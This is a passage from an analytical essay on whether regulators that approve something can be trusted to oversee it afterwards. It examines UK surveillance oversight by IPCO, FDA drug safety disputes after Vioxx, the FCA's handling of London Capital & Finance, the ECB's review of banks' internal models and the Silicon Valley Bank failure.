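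Error counts have a different weakness, which is that the agencies report many of the errors themselves. In 2024 the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency reported more errors than the year before, though none met the definition of a serious error. In 2025 four errors met it. Leveson sees a "healthy culture of self-reporting" in these reports. An increase can mean that staff are making more mistakes or that they are admitting more of them, and a low number may only mean that nobody has looked. Between 2016 and early 2019, any count based on what MI5 had told the Commissioner would have omitted its storage problems.

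IPCO can be blunt in its criticism. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes IPCO's annual report for 2025, which dealt with missing memory sticks, discs and hard drives at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. GCHQ put the losses "in the thousands", and some of the devices may hold data obtained under the Act. IPCO said it was "very concerned" and disappointed by how long GCHQ had taken to investigate. It had raised the underlying issues several years earlier, so neither its criticism nor its control over future warrants had led GCHQ to fix them promptly.

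In the same annual report, IPCO was less critical of a different failure. GCHQ had wrongly linked phone numbers or online accounts to terrorism in a small number of cases, because an unusual internet application made its method unreliable. Police or border officers stopped five people at ports or airports, detained them and copied their devices. IPCO concluded that "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong" and that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem.

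A critic of the dual role would expect this contrast, because lost memory sticks are purely GCHQ's fault, whereas a flawed method of finding suspects may have relied on data from warrants that Judicial Commissioners approved. But the report did not identify the application or the powers GCHQ had used, and its conclusion may be correct. Two findings are also too few to establish a pattern.

IPCO's favourable findings about undercover policing raise a similar difficulty. In 2024 it reviewed how authorities across the UK authorise and manage undercover officers, and found good levels of compliance. Judicial Commissioners approve long deployments after inspections by IPCO's own staff, so the review partly covered a process in which IPCO takes part. The police may have been doing well, but an outsider cannot tell from IPCO's conclusion alone.

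It would be more informative to know how often inspectors decide that a commissioner should have refused a warrant, and how many approvals they re-examined. Finding no such cases in five files would mean little, but if there were none in five thousand, either the approvals were excellent or the inspectors were unwilling to criticise them. To find out which, security-cleared judges from outside IPCO could read a random sample of the same applications without knowing what the commissioners had decided. Some disagreement would be legitimate because proportionality is a matter of judgement, but a large gap between the judges' findings and those of IPCO's inspectors would still be worth explaining.

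### Canada, Germany and the Netherlands

Other democracies have divided the work differently.

| Country | Who approves | Who checks later |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Judicial Commissioners in IPCO | Inspectors in IPCO |
| Canada | Intelligence Commissioner | A separate review agency |
| Germany | Judicial arm of the Independent Control Council | Administrative arm of the same council |
| Netherlands | TIB | CTIVD, a separate body |

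In Canada, the Intelligence Commissioner decides whether a minister's reasons for authorising certain intelligence activities are reasonable. A separate body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, examines what the intelligence services do afterwards, so an inspector who doubts an approval is questioning another organisation's decision.

The Commissioner's published figures have the same limits as Britain's. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026) lists 14 decisions in 2025, a record for the office, of which 13 were full approvals and one was a partial approval. In the partial case, the minister had not explained how a proposed new class of otherwise unlawful acts would respect legal limits or affect institutions such as universities and the press. An observer who looked only at the approvals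 might conclude that the office approves requests without scrutinizing them.

The decisions also contained 33 remarks on legal or factual concerns that were not serious enough to block an approval. The office reports that the agencies changed policies and practices in response, and that the improvements included dealing with past compliance incidents. By the office's account, then, an approver without its own inspectorate can still influence what agencies do after an approval, because it can ask for better information in the next application. This provides some of the benefit Anderson expected from dialogue, but the Commissioner can only remark on problems that appear in the files or that someone else reports.

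Germany's arrangement is closer to Britain's. The Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022, oversees the foreign intelligence service's interception of communications. Judges in one arm approve measures in advance, and officials in the other check that the service carries them out lawfully. As at IPCO, the two groups can share secret information easily, but an official who thinks the judges made a mistake has to raise it within the same institution.

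The Netherlands started with a sharper division between approval and oversight and has been moving away from it. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 shifted some of the control over operations against foreign hackers from the TIB, which approves operations in advance, to the CTIVD, which can examine them while they are running and order the services to stop. This suits operations whose targets change quickly, since an advance permit may soon be out of date. But a reviewer that lets an operation continue has made a decision that it may later have to defend. The European Court of Human Rights criticised a similar mixture of operational decisions and complaint handling at the Swedish inspectorate.

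The draft law of August 2026 would go further and merge the two roles. That could save some work, since the two bodies have to read many of the same files. Before any merger, the CTIVD could record how often it disagrees with the TIB's approvals, and the new body could later publish the same figure for its own approvals. A sharp drop would give parliament a reason to have outsiders re-examine some of the files, though it would not prove that the inspectors had become reluctant to criticise, because the temporary law and changes in the services' work would also affect the figure.

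## Inquiries into medicines regulators

Surveillance is secret, so outsiders can seldom compare an inspector's recommendations with what the approvers then did. Medicines regulators leave a fuller record because doctors and companies report side effects, researchers publish studies, and legislators can demand their internal documents after a disaster. After the painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004, two large American inquiries examined how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated drugs it had already approved.

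### Two unequal offices

As Carpenter had pointed out, the Office of New Drugs kept control of the drugs it approved. If a danger emerged later, the office decided whether to seek a stronger warning on the label, limit who could get the drug or propose withdrawing its approval. The Office of Drug Safety, which advised it, became the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology in May 2006, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Science of Safety* (2007). The FDA had therefore given a separate office the job of looking for faults in approved drugs, but left the power to act on them with the office that had approved the drugs.

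The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two offices at the request of two committee chairmen. The fiscal year 2005 figures below come from GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006).

| | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Part of spending paid by company fees | $57.2 million | $7.6 million |
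| Typical training | Medicine, pharmacology, toxicology | Pharmacy, epidemiology |
| Main evidence | Clinical trials | Reports of side effects, studies of patients in ordinary care |
| Role once a drug is on sale | Decides | Advises |

The staff numbers exaggerate the imbalance, because the larger office also reviewed every new application. The FDA estimated that this office spent 51% of its working time on safety, before or after approval. But its staff had deadlines for reviewing applications and none for acting on warnings about approved drugs. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund faster reviews. In return, the FDA aimed to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of urgent ones within six, as the National Academies' *Natural History of a Drug* explains. Until 2002 the FDA could not spend any of the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. An overworked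 reviewer therefore had good reason to put new applications ahead of safety warnings, even if she had no wish to defend her earlier approvals.

The safety staff's written analyses, called consults, began with reports of suspected side effects. Safety evaluators looked for a pattern in the reports, and epidemiologists sometimes compared the estimated rate of the problem in users with the rate in people not taking the drug. The main monitoring division completed about 600 consults in fiscal year 2004. The Office of New Drugs, which approved drugs, had requested 71% of them. The division had started only 7% itself, a share that had been falling. The approving office therefore set much of the safety staff's agenda, though it often requested a consult because a company had just told it about a risk.

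Several safety staff told GAO that finished consults could fall into a "black hole". The director of the Office of New Drugs acknowledged that his staff probably did not always explain why they had rejected a recommendation. The safety office could not challenge this effectively because its database did not record what its staff had recommended or what happened next. When GAO asked for a summary of the safety actions recommended in 2004, the office could not supply one. The office also had eight directors in ten years, four of them acting.

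### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis drug made by Merck, in May 1999. To show that it caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding than other painkillers, Merck ran a trial comparing it with an older drug, naproxen. More patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen. The FDA later added this result to the label, but Senator Charles Grassley (2004) asked the agency why it had left the cardiovascular findings out of the warning section, where an FDA reviewer, Dr Targum, had wanted them.

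In 2001, the safety office examined reports of heart problems among people taking Vioxx. Many of these people were elderly and would have had a high rate of heart attacks anyway, so the staff concluded that they could not establish from the reports that Vioxx was the cause. GAO adds that some researchers and FDA staff believed the earlier studies, including Merck's trial, justified restricting or withdrawing the drug sooner.

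An independent safety agency that relied on the same reports might well have left Vioxx on sale in 2001. It would have needed a long trial designed to measure heart attacks, and the FDA had no general power to require one after approval.

By 2004 David Graham, the safety office's associate director for science and medicine, had led a study of the records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider. Of these patients, 26,748 had taken Vioxx. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, the study found that high doses tripled the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death. Grassley accused FDA officials of having silenced Graham several weeks before the drug came off the market.

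Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 (*Opening Statement of U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*, 2004). PBS reported that one of the company's studies had shown a doubled risk of heart attack and stroke. The FDA had not ordered the withdrawal.

Graham told the Senate Finance Committee on 18 November that the episode was "a profound regulatory failure" and that the FDA "as currently configured, is incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx" (Los Angeles Times, 2004). He also said that colleagues had asked him to keep his concerns to himself or change his conclusions, according to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*. His explanation was close to Carpenter's. He told the senators that the Office of New Drugs was generally very reluctant to restrict or withdraw drugs it had approved, according to a summary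 by the World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet.

Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died. These figures imply between about 26,000 and 56,000 deaths. He projected them from the risks seen in Merck's trials, so their accuracy depends on how closely ordinary users resembled the trial patients and on what doses they took. His study that summer had estimated 38,000 additional cases, a figure he described as conservative.

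The FDA's answer came from Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, the office whose decisions were in dispute. She told the senators that American drug review was "a gold standard". Graham's superior rejected his warnings about other drugs still on sale. HealthDay (2004) reported that Kweder and the FDA's acting head, Lester Crawford, pointed to a five-step plan to strengthen drug safety. But according to the Pink Sheet's *"Independent" Drug Safety Office Is Goal Of Senate Vioxx Investigation*, Kweder also said that an independent safety office within the FDA merited consideration, which was surprising because her own office stood to lose power.

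The hearing established that Graham, a senior safety scientist, and the approving office disagreed sharply, but not why. Both sides had an interest in the answer, including Graham, whose office would have gained from the reform he wanted. GAO looked at other drugs to find out whether the approvers habitually resisted bad news.

### Four drugs and four different disputes

GAO read internal documents and interviewed the people involved to reconstruct how the FDA handled four drugs with serious safety problems. In parts of two cases, it found that safety staff pressed for action while the staff who had approved the drug resisted. If reluctance to admit a mistake were the main influence on the FDA's decisions, this pattern should have appeared in all four cases.

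The FDA approved the painkiller Bextra in 2001, and by 2002 it had received reports of severe and sometimes fatal skin reactions. The agency's approval and safety offices agreed to add this risk to the label. In March 2004 the safety staff asked for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. They had found that the reported rate of these reactions was 8 to 13 times higher than for similar drugs and 20 times higher than in the general population.

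The approving office disagreed and requested a comparison with an antibiotic that, like Bextra, contained sulfa. The safety staff made the comparison but objected that the antibiotic had been on sale for more than 30 years and treated acute infections that could be life-threatening, whereas Bextra relieved chronic pain. Bextra's rate was still higher. The office next asked for a comparison with three other anti-inflammatory drugs, one of which had no reported cases. It then accepted the boxed warning, about five months after the safety staff had recommended it.

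Asking for more evidence does not prove bias, because more evidence can improve a decision, but the answer had barely changed since March. The exchange could reflect the biased judgement that Schultze and colleagues observed, or an office that sincerely wanted a higher standard of proof. In February 2005 two advisory committees of outside experts voted 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep Bextra on the market. Two months later the FDA still asked the company to withdraw it.

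The dispute over Arava, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, was sharper, but the approving office may have been right. In March 2001 a safety evaluator found 11 cases of liver failure or fatal hepatitis among users and recommended a stronger label. The approving office doubted that Arava was responsible. The campaign group Public Citizen petitioned for a ban in 2002, and the safety staff who reviewed the evidence also concluded that Arava should come off the market.

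The approving office then sought other opinions. A panel of senior staff from both offices examined 16 cases of acute liver failure, and most members thought Arava was the likely cause in only two. Outside consultants, including two liver specialists, found no definite cases, though they considered some possible. The head of the safety office also disagreed with his staff's recommendation. But a safety evaluator who had not worked on the first analysis looked at 13 foreign cases and found a possible link, consistent with her colleagues' findings.

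In March 2003 the approving office asked an advisory committee whether Arava's benefits outweighed its risks, but did not let the safety staff present their analysis because it considered the work scientifically poor. The committee voted unanimously that they did. The vote would carry more weight if the members had heard the opposing case from the safety staff themselves. The FDA strengthened the drug's warnings that year and left it on sale.

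In February 2004 the approving office also stopped a safety epidemiologist from presenting evidence that antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. It thought his analysis was too preliminary, because drug companies might have classified events inconsistently, and asked outside experts to review every case. The epidemiologist had warned that this would take months and proposed discouraging use of all but one of the drugs in depressed children in the meantime. In October the FDA asked for boxed warnings about the risk he had identified. The heads of the Office of New Drugs and of the FDA's drug centre later told GAO that restricting his presentation had been a mistake.

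The other two cases fit the theory poorly. With Baycol, a cholesterol drug that could cause a fatal breakdown of muscle, the approvers showed little attachment to a recent decision once the evidence was strong. When a safety evaluator raised reports of deaths in April 2001, the medical officer responsible for the drug agreed that they were alarming and asked for more analysis. Many of the deaths were among patients on the highest dose, which the FDA had approved only nine months earlier. By July the FDA was telling the company that it might withdraw that dose, and in August the company took every dose off the market.

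From 1995 onwards, the FDA repeatedly changed the label of **Propulsid**, a heartburn drug that could disturb the heart's rhythm. Staff in both offices wanted stronger action. The medical officer in charge of the drug at the Office of New Drugs told a meeting of senior managers that it should come off the market, but the agency continued to revise the label. A study the agency supported later found that a new warning in 1998 had not significantly reduced the share of users who should never have received the drug. The company withdrew Propulsid in 2000, shortly before an advisory committee was due to discuss it.

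In the Propulsid case, the resistance came from managers above the official who knew the drug best. They may have been protecting the agency's earlier approval, but they also had to consider whether a withdrawal would survive a challenge. The division responsible for the drug asked colleagues what evidence it would need. They advised it to show that doctors were still prescribing the drug in dangerous combinations despite the warnings, and gathering that evidence takes time.

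### Other reasons the approvers might resist

The two offices differed in their methods and priorities, as well as in who had approved the drug. Physicians in the approving office were used to randomised trials. Epidemiologists studied patients whose doctors had chosen the treatment, and sicker patients may get different drugs. The physicians also wanted doctors to have a range of treatments to offer. An approving office with such physicians might reject a safety consult even if another agency had approved the drug.

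The FDA's weak powers gave it another reason to hesitate. From 2000 to early 2006, ten drugs left the American market for safety reasons, all withdrawn voluntarily by the companies. The FDA could suspend an approval immediately only if a drug was an imminent hazard, and it had used that power once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Otherwise it had to offer a hearing first, so it usually negotiated, which was quicker. Negotiating also let the agency avoid formally ruling that a drug it had approved was unsafe, so voluntary withdrawals are poor evidence that a regulator is willing to reverse itself.

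The FDA also had little money to settle these disputes with better data. Its contracts for studying large databases of patient records were worth $1.6 million in fiscal year 2006, according to the Institute of Medicine. That was not enough to complete a single high-priority study of the heart risks of drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spent $13 million in 2004 on a similar programme for vaccines alone.

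Neither inquiry compared how directors of the review divisions responded to warnings about drugs approved during their own tenure and drugs approved under a predecessor. This comparison could separate commitment from the other causes. If a director responded more slowly to equally strong warnings about drugs approved during their own tenure, professional training could not explain the difference.

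### The case against a separate agency

In response to the controversy, the FDA commissioned the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, to review the whole drug safety system. The Institute's committee interviewed current and former FDA staff and made 25 recommendations. Its report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), describes an agency whose managers treated the safety staff as marginal. Some managers told the committee that the safety staff lacked the skills for a larger role, and dismissed the conflict between the offices as a squabble.

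The committee came close to concluding that the FDA was committed to its past approvals. It noted that organisations tend to make "sunk cost" errors, continuing with a course of action because they have invested so much in it, and it saw signs of a similar attitude at the FDA. It cited indirect evidence from two surveys. In a government survey published in 2003, 18% of 401 reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite doubts about its safety, effectiveness or quality. In a survey by campaign groups three years later, 41 of 217 staff said the same. These answers are worrying, but they concern pressure before an approval and show little about how the agency responds when someone questions the approval later.

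Consumer groups and some legislators wanted a separate centre within the FDA, or a separate agency, to oversee drugs on the market. The committee opposed this for two reasons. A regulator has to weigh a drug's dangers against its benefits, and two organisations working in isolation would find that harder. The reviewers who follow a drug through its trials also learn a great deal about it, and a separate body might lose that knowledge.

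Instead, the committee recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval. It also wanted a member of the safety office to join the review team for every new drug and write the recommendations on monitoring it after approval. This would give the safety staff the knowledge they lacked, including a better sense of each drug's benefits.

The committee was right that an isolated safety agency would lose information, though a duty to share files, like the one in the Basel standard, would limit the loss. Under the committee's own plan, a safety officer who helps to shape an approval becomes partly responsible for it, and may later be reluctant to say that the monitoring plan was inadequate or that the team missed a warning. The FDA could reduce this problem by passing the drug to another safety officer after approval and keeping the first available to explain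 the file. The committee's recommendation did not include such a handover.

Shared authority also leaves unclear who decides when the offices disagree. By 2006 the FDA had created two ways to settle disputes, but nobody had used either, and GAO doubted that either was independent enough. One was a Drug Safety Oversight Board made up mostly of FDA officials. Members who had worked on a drug's approval or safety review could not vote on that drug, which kept them from judging their own decisions. But the board only advised the director of the drug centre, who managed both approvals and safety. The other was a procedure for individual employees, in which the same director helped decide whether to hear a complaint, appointed the panel's chair and made the final decision.

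The Institute left open the possibility of a separate agency later. It wrote that Congress and the health secretary might have no alternative to major structural change if its recommendations failed to restore trust.

It also argued that a drug's withdrawal does not prove that someone made a mistake in approving it, because trials cannot reveal every danger. Bromfenac, a painkiller sold for 11 months in 1997 and 1998, damaged the liver in about one user in 20,000. The National Academies note that the company would have needed to test it on 60,000 people to detect this beforehand, whereas the last stage of trials before approval usually involves a few thousand at most. If the public understood this, any regulator might find it easier to reverse an approval, because officials would lose less by admitting that the drug was dangerous. But an agency that had overlooked a clear warning in the trials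 could use the same argument as an excuse.

### After the 2007 law

The FDA published its response to the Institute of Medicine's drug safety report in January 2007 and said it was following most of the advice. The Pink Sheet's *FDA's Selective Response to the IoM Drug Safety Report* counted 18 recent policy changes and 14 new initiatives in the response, but found that several differed from the Institute's recommendations.

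That September, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which let the FDA require a company to study a serious risk after approval, impose a plan for managing the risk, and fine companies that did not comply. These powers gave the FDA leverage that Carpenter had said it lacked. The Act also required the FDA to check its database of side effects every two weeks and to build a new system for analysing patient records from many sources, and it let the FDA spend more of the companies' fees on safety work.

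The safety office's funding rose from about $31 million in fiscal year 2006 to $71 million in 2008, while funding for the Office of New Drugs, the approving office, rose from $115 million to $144 million. The approving office had nearly four times the safety office's funding in 2006 and about twice as much in 2008, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009). The safety office had 193 staff by then, but an internal review suggested that it might need more than twice as many by 2011 to do everything the new law required.

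Decision-making authority shifted much less. In a 2008 agreement, the two offices promised to contribute equally to safety decisions, a principle the FDA called "Equal Voice". The Office of New Drugs still made the final decision in most cases because, the FDA said, that office's staff had the broadest expertise in weighing a drug's risks and benefits.

By late 2009, the FDA had transferred only one power to its safety office: the review of brand names, which prevents mix-ups between drugs that sound alike. This review happens before approval, so the transfer gave the office no new power over drugs already on sale. The FDA also planned to transfer the review of certain studies done after approval, but had set no date. It had revised its procedure for employees' disputes but had not followed GAO's recommendation, made three years earlier, to make the procedure more independent.

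GAO interviewed 52 experienced employees in small groups and had each fill in a questionnaire. Three-quarters thought the safety office had gained influence since 2006, and several of its staff said they now consistently received replies to their consults. In the approving office, 14 of 22 employees considered the safety office an equal partner, but 17 of 30 in the safety office said the approvers' view still carried more weight. Of those 30, 18 expected the offices to be equal once the FDA had made all its changes.

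GAO chose these employees from particular divisions and levels of experience, so their answers may not represent those of other employees. The answers suggest that a regulator can improve communication between approvers and overseers without moving the power to decide, but they do not show whether the FDA acted sooner on dangerous drugs. If it did, the cause could be the new legal powers, the extra money or the better communication, because all three arrived at about the same time.

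### How far inquiries can be trusted

An inquiry can recover details that no statistical study would contain. GAO learned that the safety staff had written an analysis of Arava, that the approvers kept it from an advisory committee, and what reasons they gave. An outsider would have seen only a unanimous vote in the drug's favour. But GAO did not examine the approving office's internal meetings or judge whether its scientific decisions were correct, and some steps had left no documents. Its findings are therefore stronger evidence of how the approvers treated a warning than of whether they were wrong to reject it.

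Inquiries cannot show how often a dual role leads to failure, because they start from failures. GAO picked four drugs with serious problems on which the FDA had eventually acted, and cautioned that these cases did not represent the agency's other decisions. According to the introduction to its report, the Institute's committee did not investigate the handling of individual drugs in depth. Neither inquiry could show how many warnings the approving office accepted without argument, or how many false alarms it rightly rejected.

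Hindsight adds to the difficulty, because the early signs look clearer now that Vioxx is known to have caused heart attacks than they did among thousands of other reports. The safety office's 2001 conclusion helps correct for this, because its staff had no approval to defend when they reviewed some of that evidence and found it inconclusive.

The missing figures would not have been hard to collect. The FDA had about 600 consults a year, and it could have recorded each recommendation for action, the approving office's answer, its reasons and the eventual outcome. GAO recommended a system for tracking recommendations and the actions that followed. If the FDA published such a record in full, it would include the warnings that came to nothing and let outsiders check whether approvers were slower to act on drugs they had approved themselves than on drugs they had inherited.

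## Inquiries and re-inspections in financial supervision

Financial regulators give several kinds of approval, and most stay in force for years. Britain's two main financial regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. *Improving regulatory efficiency on authorisations*, by the industry lobby group TheCityUK, covers four of their approval processes: licensing a firm, varying its permissions, letting a buyer take control of it and approving its senior managers. Large banks also need a supervisor's permission to use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

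The regulator then supervises what it approved. It checks whether the firm still has enough money and competent managers, and whether the bank's model still gives sensible estimates. A British firm must meet legal "threshold conditions", which according to the tribunal decision in *EAK v FCA* include suitability, appropriate resources and being open to effective supervision. The conditions apply both to permissions a firm already has and to those it is seeking. A regulator that finds a licensed firm unsuitable is reviewing its own earlier decision only if it should never have licensed the firm.

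### London Capital and Finance

Separating approval from supervision creates the opposite danger, that each unit holds part of the evidence and nobody puts it together. London Capital and Finance (LCF) is a test case for this danger because the FCA had separate divisions for authorising and supervising firms.

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold mini-bonds, which are loans from savers to a company that pay high interest but carry a high risk of loss. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) did not regulate mini-bonds, but it regulated LCF for other business. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recounts that the FCA told LCF in December 2018 to withdraw promotional material, which it considered misleading, and that LCF became insolvent the next month. More than 11,600 people had invested £236 million, according to Financial Planning Today.

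Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge whom the FCA appointed to investigate, concluded in the *Gloster Report* (2020) that the FCA had failed to regulate LCF effectively and that the bondholders were entitled to more protection. According to FX News Group's *FCA under fire for failures of LCF regulation*, concerns about LCF's promotions came up inside the FCA on six dates in 2016 and 2017, but nobody referred them to the Supervision or Enforcement divisions. The official who reviewed LCF in the Authorisations division had no accountancy qualification. The FCA's Contact Centre, which takes calls from the public, lacked clear rules on when to pass on allegations of fraud about a regulated firm's unregulated business.

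An official can judge the risk of fraud much better from six concerns in one file than from six scattered ones. As an invented example, suppose one firm in 100 is fraudulent, and any given concern is twice as likely to arise at a fraudulent firm as at an honest one. An official who knows of one concern should put the chance of fraud at about 2%, rising to about 39% with six independent concerns. The real figure would be lower because concerns about the same firm usually overlap, but the supervisors never received the information they needed to make even a rough estimate.

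The LCF case supports the claim that regulators lose knowledge when they separate approval from oversight. It also weakens the main argument for dual-role bodies, because the FCA's divisions were part of one organisation and still did not pass on what they knew. Murray and colleagues hoped that separate departments could share what they learned through internal briefings, but at the FCA, sharing depended on individual staff recognising that something mattered to another division.

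The limits of the FCA's remit, known as the perimeter, made that harder. An official who regards mini-bonds as outside the FCA's job has little reason to mention them to the person supervising the firm's regulated business. Gloster held the executive directors of supervision responsible for a lack of awareness of the perimeter in both the authorisation and the supervision of LCF, as the chair of the Treasury Committee reminded one of them at a hearing. Merging the authorisation and supervision divisions would not have fixed this. None of these failures required anyone to defend the decision to license LCF, so the case is poor evidence either way on whether approvers are reluctant to admit mistakes.

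The Financial Conduct Authority accepted all nine recommendations that Gloster made to it. These included that staff who authorise or supervise firms should, where appropriate, consider a firm's business as a whole, and that call-handlers should refer allegations of fraud or serious irregularity to the Supervision Division. The changes kept authorisation and supervision separate but required staff to consider more of a firm's business and share more information, much as the Basel standard does when a country has a separate licensing authority. In its response, the regulator also announced £98 million for technology and data skills.

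A progress update by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2021) describes staff training, closer checks on applicants with riskier business models, and a programme called "Use it or lose it". Under this programme, staff looked for firms that had reported no income from regulated business for 12 months. From May 2021 the FCA cancelled the permissions of 166 firms, and another 33 agreed to have theirs changed. The FCA withdrew these permissions because the firms were inactive, so it did not have to review its own decisions to grant them.

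The FCA finished the changes in June 2022 and then carried out an internal assurance review. Outsiders could test the changes more directly by phoning in invented fraud warnings and counting how many reached the right supervisor.

### The European review of banks' risk models

Regulators set a bank's minimum capital (the owners' stake) as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% adds €50 million to this total, so at the international minimum of 8%, the bank needs €4 million of capital to cover the loan. A bank that uses its own model can reduce this requirement by predicting fewer defaults or smaller losses. If a supervisor approves an optimistic model, the bank has too little capital until someone reviews the model again.

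The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and inherited models that national authorities had approved. At the start of 2016 it began a targeted review of these models with those authorities. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB project report on TRIM* (2021), the ECB wanted to check whether the models met the rules and gave comparable results, and to have supervisors in different countries treat models alike.

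According to the European Central Bank's *ECB's large-scale review boosts reliability and comparability of banks' internal models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations of internal models at 65 banks and made more than 5,000 findings. The ECB ordered the banks to correct the problems by set deadlines. Risk-weighted assets for the investigated models rose by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, that increase requires about €22 billion more capital.

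It is tempting to read the €275 billion as the amount that national authorities had missed. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described it as risk that the banks had undercounted, for example by underestimating their losses when a borrower defaults. But at least three other things could have raised the total:

- The ECB applied a common interpretation of the rules, so a model that satisfied one country's reading could fail the new one.
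- The review may have brought forward part of Basel IV, a stricter set of international capital rules, as GlobalCapital's *ECB* noted at the time.
- Some models had probably aged. A model can be sound when a supervisor approves it and become unreliable as the bank's loans change.

The direction of the change is some evidence of earlier leniency. The total rose by 12%, whereas random disagreement between the old and new reviewers would have raised the figures for some models and lowered them for others, with little overall effect. Banks have a reason to choose assumptions that reduce their capital, and the first approvers may have accepted too many of these. However, stricter rules would also raise the total, so the direction alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

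The reviewers were also only partly independent of the original approvals, because the national authorities helped with the work. The ECB itself had not given those approvals, so it lacked the motive for leniency found in models of forbearance. As a new supervisor, it may even have gained from looking tough.

Someone with access to the 5,000 findings could estimate how many resulted from using fresh reviewers. They could set aside every fault that broke only a later interpretation of the rules or arose after the approval. That would leave the faults that the national authority could have seen and should have stopped. For a sample of models, the original approvers could apply the new interpretation themselves, without knowing what the inspectors had concluded. If they found the same faults, the stricter interpretation would explain most of the change, whereas if they approved the models again,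 the use of fresh reviewers would explain more of it.

Even without such a breakdown, the review shows that a regulator can re-examine a whole class of old approvals and force corrections. Reviewing so many models together may have made this easier, because a finding against one model did not single out the authority that had approved it.

### Who may lead an on-site inspection

The ECB also uses separate reviewers in its ordinary work. A Joint Supervisory Team, with staff from the ECB and national authorities, supervises each large bank from day to day. From time to time, a different team inspects the bank's risks, controls and governance in depth. The head of mission, who leads the inspection, must be independent of the Joint Supervisory Team, according to the ECB's *Public consultation on a draft guide to on-site inspections*.

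The same distinction applies to risk models. When the European Central Bank (2018) answered comments on the draft guide, it separated on-site model investigations, which an independent team conducts, from the analysis that the Joint Supervisory Team does as part of its ongoing work. It removed a term from the guide that had called both "investigations".

This arrangement meets most of the requirements for independent inspection in practice. The people who have supervised a bank for years, and may have told their superiors that it was sound, do not lead the inquiry into its soundness. They also have a reason to be candid beforehand because they expect an outside head of mission. Hertzberg and colleagues found a similar effect among loan officers who expected a successor.

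This independence creates some duplicated work for banks. During the consultation, they complained that inspectors and permanent supervisors often asked for the same information, and they proposed putting a senior member of the supervisory team on each inspection. That person would know the bank well but might also steer colleagues away from old misjudgements. It would be safer for the supervisor to hand over the files and answer questions while the head of mission decides what to report.

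An inspector can be independent of the supervisory team without being independent of the approval. If a national authority approved a bank's model in 2012 and one of its officials now leads the inspection, that official has to judge a colleague's decision, even if they never belonged to the Joint Supervisory Team. A rule aimed at self-review would also exclude anyone from the unit that approved the model. It would apply long before anyone considered a penalty, unlike the separation at issue in the French banking commission case.

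### Four examinations of the Silicon Valley Bank failure

When a bank collapses, someone has to examine how it was supervised. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 prompted at least four attempts to do so.

SVB had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. Because 94% of its deposits were uninsured, customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

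California had chartered the bank, so the Federal Reserve had to judge only its own supervision, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco carried out under the authority of the Board in Washington. A regulator reviewing its own oversight has much the same difficulty admitting error as one reviewing its own approval.

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, oversaw an internal review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and published it seven weeks after the bank failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also faulted its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. Those supervisors had 31 open findings against SVB, compared with around 10 at other banks, Blockworks reported. In November 2022 the Fed said it planned to lower SVB's rating for managing interest rate risk, but the bank failed before it did so.

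The Fed's review of SVB's failure criticised the Fed in public, but Barr, who led it, had become vice chair for supervision only in July 2022, and much of his criticism concerned policies he had inherited. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of SVB's size in 2018, and the Fed loosened them further under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. The review concluded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient, according to RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Experiments on commitment suggest that people find it easier to fault a predecessor's decision than their own.

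The review also did not mention that SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed this out, as quoted in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. The omission does not prove that the reviewers were protecting the Fed, but an outside reviewer would have had less reason to leave out Becker's board seat.

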